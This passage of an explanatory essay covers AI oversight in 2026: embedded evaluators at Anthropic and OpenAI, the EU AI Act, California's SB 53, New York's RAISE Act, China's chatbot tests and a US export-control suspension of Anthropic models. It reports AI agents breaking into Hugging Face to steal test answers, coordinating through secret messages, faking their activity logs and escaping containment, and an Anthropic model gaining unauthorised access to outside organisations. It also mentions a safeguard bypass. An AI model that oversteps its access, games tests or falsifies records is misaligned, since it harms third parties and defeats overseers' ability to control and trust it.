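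The post is a polemic, and METR's published disagreements are evidence against the post's claim that the arrangement is only for show. But METR and Anthropic have so far agreed that the overall risk is low. A harder test would be a case where METR thinks a model is too dangerous to keep training, because METR has no power to stop the work. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it audited anyone or provided meaningful oversight.

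Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture has a more direct conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work itself, although it thinks the money should come from a shared fund or the government. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Anthropic's programming tool, so it has two commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of evaluation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators, including how to fund them.

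### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised that outside evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models.

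The terms vary, and two of the assessors have described theirs in some detail.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
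| Publication | No company approval needed | Two reports, including what it couldn't assess | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
| Company's power | Can require redactions in preset categories | Can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Approves staff and extra access, and can request redactions of non-public information |

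OpenAI can also request publication delays. A delay is reasonable if a report reveals a security flaw that the company needs time to fix, but a long delay could make a warning useless because developers release new models so often.

The limit on internal models matters most. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will test at least one internal model but can't publish the results. Apollo Research thinks testing before release misses these models. An unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than the company's executives will see it, but the public and the government may not. Transluce rejects the term "employee-level" for its access. It takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

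Assessors also have trouble using what employees tell them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches the assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is worrying because the people at Boeing who knew about the slow pilot were employees, who might have talked to an outsider in private.

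According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz thinks the four organisations are good choices but that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, and both judgements seem right. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes useful work that no outsider could do a year earlier. Because Apollo has the right to explain the limits of its work, readers can at least discount the results accordingly.

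### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the state create a market for inspectors. Governments would set the results they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, which would write its own detailed rules and could change them quickly. The state would check whether the regulators met its targets and withdraw the licences of those that didn't.

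Private regulators could pay salaries that attract people from AI companies, and competition would reward the regulators that found cheaper or better tests. Proposals for independent verification organisations, which Fathom promotes, are similar. The state would authorise private bodies to check developers against safety requirements, and in some versions a developer that passes would get some protection from lawsuits.

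But developers may choose the most lenient regulator. The company in the earlier example loses 5.18 by testing, so it would pay up to that much more for a regulator that didn't require the test. If the state catches one lenient approval in ten and withdraws the regulator's licence, leniency is unprofitable only if the licence is worth at least 52 to the regulator. Protecting certified companies from lawsuits makes this worse. A company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would want a strict inspector, but it would want a lenient one if a certificate shielded it completely from liability.

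Banks have shopped for regulators in much this way. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for leniency. The same office supervised Washington Mutual, which in 2008 became the largest American bank ever to fail. Congress voted to abolish the office two years later.

The way the state pays regulators can affect how vigilant they are. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market of regulators using evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread. Paying regulators only when they caught an unsafe developer worked badly in the model. Developers behaved better under vigilant regulators, who then had little left to catch and so earned little from their effort. Paying regulators by default, and withholding the money if they missed something they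 should have caught, worked better, but it requires the state to find out what they missed.

A market for private regulators would also have few customers in frontier AI. If there are five developers and three regulators, losing one client could ruin a regulator, so developers may not believe it would fail them. The state could assign regulators to developers and pay the regulators from a shared levy, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors. This would remove much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark value, but with so few developers, independence is probably worth more. The government would still need its own experts to recheck the regulators' work, and a shortage of such experts is one of the main reasons for using private regulators.

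## What do AI laws now in force require?

METR works inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research inside OpenAI, at the companies' invitation. Laws that require developers to disclose any information about their models are recent. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which has taken effect in stages since 2025. California has regulated frontier models since January 2026, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but its consumer protection law applies to AI companies as it does to other businesses.

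A law can require a developer to disclose what it does about safety, or to be safe. The company in the earlier example could test its model before releasing it. Under a duty to disclose, it has to say whether it ran the test, and it can comply by truthfully saying no. Under a duty to be safe, it has to run the test or do something equally good. California and New York rely mostly on disclosure, while the EU and China go further, in very different ways.

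### Uses that the EU bans or restricts

The AI Act regulates most AI by its use, and Article 5 bans a short list of uses. Employers may not use AI to read their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may give people a "social score" that leads to unjustified treatment. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding an abducted child. Fines for breaking these bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

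Article 5 also bans AI that manipulates people into harming themselves or others. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps send clingy messages when users say goodbye. These messages might qualify, but a regulator would have to show that the technique was purposefully manipulative and likely to cause significant harm. That is difficult when nobody knows whether the developer trained the app to behave this way.

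In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that added two bans, which began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, nobody may sell or use an AI system that generates intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or one that generates child sexual abuse material. Apps that "undress" people in photographs are a clear example of an externality, because the person in the picture neither bought the app nor agreed to its use.

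The same amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses. These include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A company that sells AI for these purposes will have to assess its risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs and make sure a person can oversee it. Ted's program for screening job applications, which inferred race from names and addresses, would be high-risk. The rules that might have caught the problem were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

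The European Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed might not be ready in time. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the proposal tied the new dates to the readiness of those standards. The amendment also gives companies more freedom to process personal data when they check for bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That should ease the kind of conflict between audits and privacy that made New York City's hiring law hard to apply.

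### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

A chatbot has too many uses to regulate one by one, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Every developer that sells one in the EU has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Some open-weight models are exempt from the documentation rules.)

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This threshold covers many more models than the 10²⁶ in President Biden's executive order. GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, falls between the two. A developer can try to show that a model above the Act's threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below it, for instance because many businesses use them.

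The developer of such a model has to test it, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce any systemic risks. It also has to protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. This is a duty to be safe, because publishing a serious risk without reducing it isn't enough. But the Act doesn't set an acceptable level of risk.

The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 leaves much of that decision to developers. A company that signs the safety chapter sets its own limits on risk in advance and promises not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them. It also explains those limits to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter,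 and Meta refused to sign.

This arrangement is close to requiring a safety case without a licence, since a developer can release a model without the AI Office's permission. But since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It is doubtful whether the office has enough staff to do this well. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

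### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

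SB 53 does not set a standard of safety. Analysts for the California State Assembly wrote that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only makes developers explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. But a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes, so its voluntary promises are binding until it changes them. It can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not prevent a change like Anthropic's in February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause.

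*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53's approach as a way to gather evidence. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule might soon be useless, while waiting might leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies choose their own precautions and gives officials some means of checking them. The checking is less developed, and the paper acknowledges that California still has to build up its capacity for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

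Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that limited some reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum was $1 million per violation.

SB 53's protection for whistleblowers was also narrowed, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a breach of the law. A disclosure law like SB 53 leaves many dangers legal, so the general law may not protect her if she reports one of them.

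New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version forbade developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, objecting that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replaces the ban with disclosure requirements. It closely follows California's law, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

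New York's version is tougher in some ways. Developers get 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write detailed rules, which lets it fix gaps without a new law. Large developers pay for the office's work. Congress could override both laws.

| | EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
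| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who it mainly covers | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or models the Commission adds | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | The same |
| What the public gets | A summary of training data | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same |
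| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | The EU's general whistleblower directive applies | Protects safety staff, who also get an anonymous channel | No rule of its own |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
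| Must the developer reduce risk? | Yes | Only as its own framework promises | Only as its own framework promises |

BillTrack50's summary of the amending bill is the source for the New York penalties. A large developer that fails to file a required statement about itself also faces a fine of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

Fines on this scale may not affect a large developer's decisions. Suppose each unit in the earlier example is $1 million and the company has promised to test its models. Skipping the test saves it $5.18 million, so even a certain fine of $1 million wouldn't make it test. The original $10 million maximum would have, if the company thought the chance of a full fine was above about 52%. In the EU, a developer with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million, and a 1% chance of that would be enough to make it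 test. California could count several violations, and a public finding that a company broke its word might hurt it more than the fine, but the difference between the California and EU penalties is still large.

### China's tests of what a model says

Unlike the EU and the American states, China reviews AI services before the public can use them. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this works like a licence for public chatbots. The internet regulator reported that 346 services had completed the filing by the end of March 2025.

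The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce material that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Services must avoid discrimination and respect other people's rights, which Western regulators also want.

Officials made these principles testable. A 2024 technical document, since adopted as a national standard, lists 31 risks, from political content to inaccurate medical answers. The developer must write at least 2,000 questions covering these risks and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything.

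This is a real duty to meet a standard, and it shows that a state can write such a standard when it has decided what it wants a model to say. But the standard enforces the government's view of what society needs, and citizens can't vote out the people who wrote it. Meeting it would also reveal little about the dangers of frontier models that worry people most. A chatbot could answer all 2,000 questions perfectly and still try to escape from a test environment. The measures also don't apply to models that a company doesn't offer to the public.

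### A hack that fell outside the rules

The new reporting laws faced a test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a hacking test they were supposed to be taking offline. About 1,200 agents found a message board where other agents had been leaving secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. On 10 August an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

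*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why. California, New York and Illinois give "critical safety incident" the same definition, which has four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

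When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes deception much easier to establish than it was when the state official spoke. The test was also meant to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Catastrophic risk remains difficult to establish, since the hack injured nobody and did limited damage. A regulator could reasonably argue that agents that escape, cooperate and falsify records make a catastrophe more likely, but a company could reasonably disagree.

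Arnold and Llerena object to making a basic report depend on questions like these, because officials often need the report to find out whether a model deceived anyone or how dangerous it is. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring short reports of a wider range of events, including surprising behaviour and security failures that do no harm, and applying the strict conditions only to more burdensome disclosures. Reports like these could have helped the operators of Three Mile Island learn from the stuck valve in Ohio. The drawbacks are more paperwork and a risk that officials miss an important report among many trivial ones.

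Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress when he made that claim about the hack, and nobody can know how officials would have applied the bill. OpenAI seems to have moved closer to Wiener's position. It opposed SB 1047, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

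### Have developers complied?

Developers have published the documents that are easiest to check. Anthropic, for example, released a separate compliance framework for SB 53 before the law took effect. It is much harder to tell whether companies do what their documents promise. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

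In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in violation of its own safety commitments. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. They disagreed partly about what OpenAI's framework meant, and the Midas Project argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Midas Project's founder told Fortune that SB 53 sets a low standard because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about following it. A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to make them vague, and Stelling and colleagues had already found that many such promises were vague.

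KQED also reports a warning from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI developers, that many developers were weakening their safety commitments without announcing it. If a large developer has weakened its official framework since January 2026 without publishing the change, it has probably broken SB 53. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the EU appears to have fined a developer under these laws.

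The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after getting its new powers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to Euractiv, OpenAI had also notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. OpenAI didn't have to report the same event in California.

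In October the Commission confirmed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. One of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

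*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and at least one of the models in the Hugging Face hack was unreleased. But the Act's preamble says developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, and the code of practice also covers development. If the exemption applies, the Act's safety duties will begin only after some of the most dangerous testing is over.

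*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules that would give the AI Office five years to impose a fine. Each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This would give officials time to build a case, but the model in question would probably be obsolete before they finished.

### Older laws against new incidents

American officials have mostly responded to the incidents with laws that don't mention AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against any company whose practices are unfair or deceptive. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wanted records of security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials, and privacy policies. Curi's source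 said it also planned to make top AI executives testify about their products.

The marketing materials matter because a company deceives its customers if it advertises safeguards it doesn't have. Disclosure laws also help the FTC, since investigators can check the claims in every framework that a developer publishes. The FTC can compel answers, which METR and Apollo Research can't. But its power to act on unfair practices depends on substantial injury to consumers, and the victim in the best-known incident was another AI company. It also usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this law, but it can obtain an order to change the company's conduct and seek fines if the company breaks the order.

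State attorneys general have similar powers. Fifteen states jointly demanded answers from OpenAI about the hack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued the company on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

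No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab faces the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint's first page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The nuisance law dates from 1872, and officials have long used such laws to stop things like pollution. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which goes far beyond a $1 million fine. California's legislature never specified how securely a developer must contain a model during testing, so if the state wins, a judge will have to decide that.

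## What happened when the US government intervened in model releases in 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two most powerful models three days after their release, and within hours nobody could use them. By comparison, California took about four months to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Congress has never given the department the power to license AI models, so officials relied on export law and a private letter. The episode shows what officials can do quickly without a law written for the purpose.

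### The voluntary order

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which ruled out licensing. The order followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

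Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for early access to models before their public release. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

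Section 3(c) says nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that big developers might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme, that the definition might cover too few models, and that 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The definition also depends only on hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon wouldn't qualify a model.

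### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of those safeguards, and the government heard about it.

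What happened next is disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) cites David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Sacks said the flaw gave people the "operability of a cyber weapon".

The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this would happen and wanted to stop Americans from using Fable 5 too.

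In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the reported bypass of the model's safeguards was narrow and revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It suspected that no developer could make its safeguards perfect, so holding every developer to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a transparent process set out in law.

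On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) reports that the exemption covered the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for testing.

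Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. This supports the company's side, but it is the company's own summary of CAISI's view. The quick return of Fable 5 doesn't show who was right, because an official had told Axios that the model should be withheld until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take only a few weeks.

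Lutnick explained the decision differently, writing on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That is not quite social alignment, because one administration decided in private what those interests were, and Fable has users all over the world.

### Is using a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

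The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other applies when there is an unacceptable risk that something will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is an odd basis for a rule that covered every foreign national, including civilians in allied countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for it.

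Even if the law covers AI models, Commerce still has to show that Anthropic was exporting one. The simplest kind of export is sending an item out of the country. A company also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. BIS has said that a release has to reveal the technology, and that the possibility of access isn't enough.

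| What happens | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic sends the model's trained parameters abroad | Probably, if the law covers AI models, because the parameters are the technology itself |
| A foreign employee in California works with the parameters | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A foreign customer sends a question and reads the answer | Doubtful, because the parameters never leave Anthropic's servers |
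| The answer contains information needed to make a controlled item | Possibly, because the answer might itself be controlled technology |

Almost all of Anthropic's foreign users fall in the third row, where the government's case is weak. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export law. This suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

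Rozenshtein, a law professor writing in Lawfare, still calls the legal framework "facially plausible". He doubts that using a model remotely is an export, but thinks the government could rely on the fourth row of the table. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of Fable's answers might help people build controlled hacking tools. Commerce would then have to argue that banning all foreign access was a justified precaution because Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably stop those answers. The order's legality would therefore depend partly on facts that Anthropic and the government dispute.

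Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, considers the letter's actual wording and is more sceptical. The letter names the two models, not their answers, and doesn't identify which controlled items the answers might help someone build. Answers that a model hasn't yet generated also amount only to potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

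The essay also considers whether Commerce could argue that letting a foreign company use a model is almost the same as handing it over. The company could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of using. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work laboriously backwards from it to the source code. If that possibility doesn't make access to object code an export, it is hard to see why distillation should make access to a model one.

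Both readings treat the trained parameters as technology and doubt that remote use is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay is more persuasive about the letter Commerce sent, but Rozenshtein's argument might support a narrower letter aimed at particular dangerous answers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on the main question.

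### What speed gained and what it cost

The order shows that the government can take a model off the market in an evening. The EU's AI Office, by comparison, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after it got the power to enforce its rules. The order could take effect that quickly, and be undone easily, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on servers that Anthropic and its partners control.

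It is harder to say how much the order improved safety. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, the order probably prevented few attacks. It also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to find and fix security flaws. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that this weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies. If Sacks is right, the harm from an 18-day suspension was small compared with the benefit.

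Officials had asked Anthropic to act before they sent the letter, so it had some warning, but the order took effect at once. Whether a few more days of talks would have been worthwhile depends on how dangerous the flaw was. Suppose that suspending the model for 18 days causes its users and developer a loss of 1 unit a day, and that leaving it on for those days would do 1,000 units of damage, spread evenly, if the flaw is dangerous. With a 2% chance of danger, an immediate suspension causes a loss of 18 units and prevents 20 units of expected damage, so it is barely worthwhile. Talking for two days first adds about 2.2 units of expected damage but avoids 2 units of losses, so it is the better choice if the talks have more than about a 1.4% chance of showing that a harmless flaw is harmless. With a 20% chance of danger, the delay adds about 22 units of expected damage, and suspending at once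 is better even if the talks were certain to identify a harmless flaw.

The government's own estimate of the danger therefore matters a great deal, but it didn't publish one. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", referring to reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that officials might have known more to begin with if, in January 2025, the Trump administration hadn't scrapped a Biden-era scheme for collecting developers' test results.

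Few people had to agree to the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler said that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval and that they hadn't reviewed this one. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, four members of Congress (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans, asked Lutnick whether he had skipped a legally required public notice process. They also asked what evidence he had, who could restore access and what criteria that person would use. They shouldn't have had to ask the last two questions, because a company that loses its main product should know how to get it back.

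Anthropic won clearance for wider use of Mythos 5 by negotiating. Its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, kept out of the way to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. A company valued at more than $900 billion can get such meetings. A start-up might have had to wait much longer or go to court.

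Perhaps the most serious concern is whether the government treated companies equally. Commerce wrote only to Anthropic, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove that the government was punishing the company. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting security flaws, which is a reason to start with Anthropic. But the government hasn't published its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it acted to protect security or to punish the company.

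OpenAI had an easier time than Anthropic, which had to withdraw a product that people were already using. The government asked OpenAI before the launch not to release GPT-5.6 widely, so on 26 June the company released it only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad release.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also acted before any accident when it closed five reactors in 1979, but a law gave it that power and its reason was public. A regulator can therefore act quickly and still explain itself. A law on AI could let officials suspend a model immediately and require them to justify the decision within days. Some bills before Congress would create a power to restrict models.

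### A framework that the public can't read

On 4 August the White House presented its voluntary framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News, or by 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

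Most of what is known about the framework comes from people who have seen or heard about it. Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but that officials haven't clearly defined either condition. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the finished product. Officials from several parts of the administration review it, with no single agency in charge. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment that records everyone's access, and the company may have to limit its own employees' use of it.

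That last condition could reduce the risk of a company using a dangerous model internally before anyone outside has checked it. But a review of nearly finished models would come too late to prevent an accident during training or early testing, such as the escape of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

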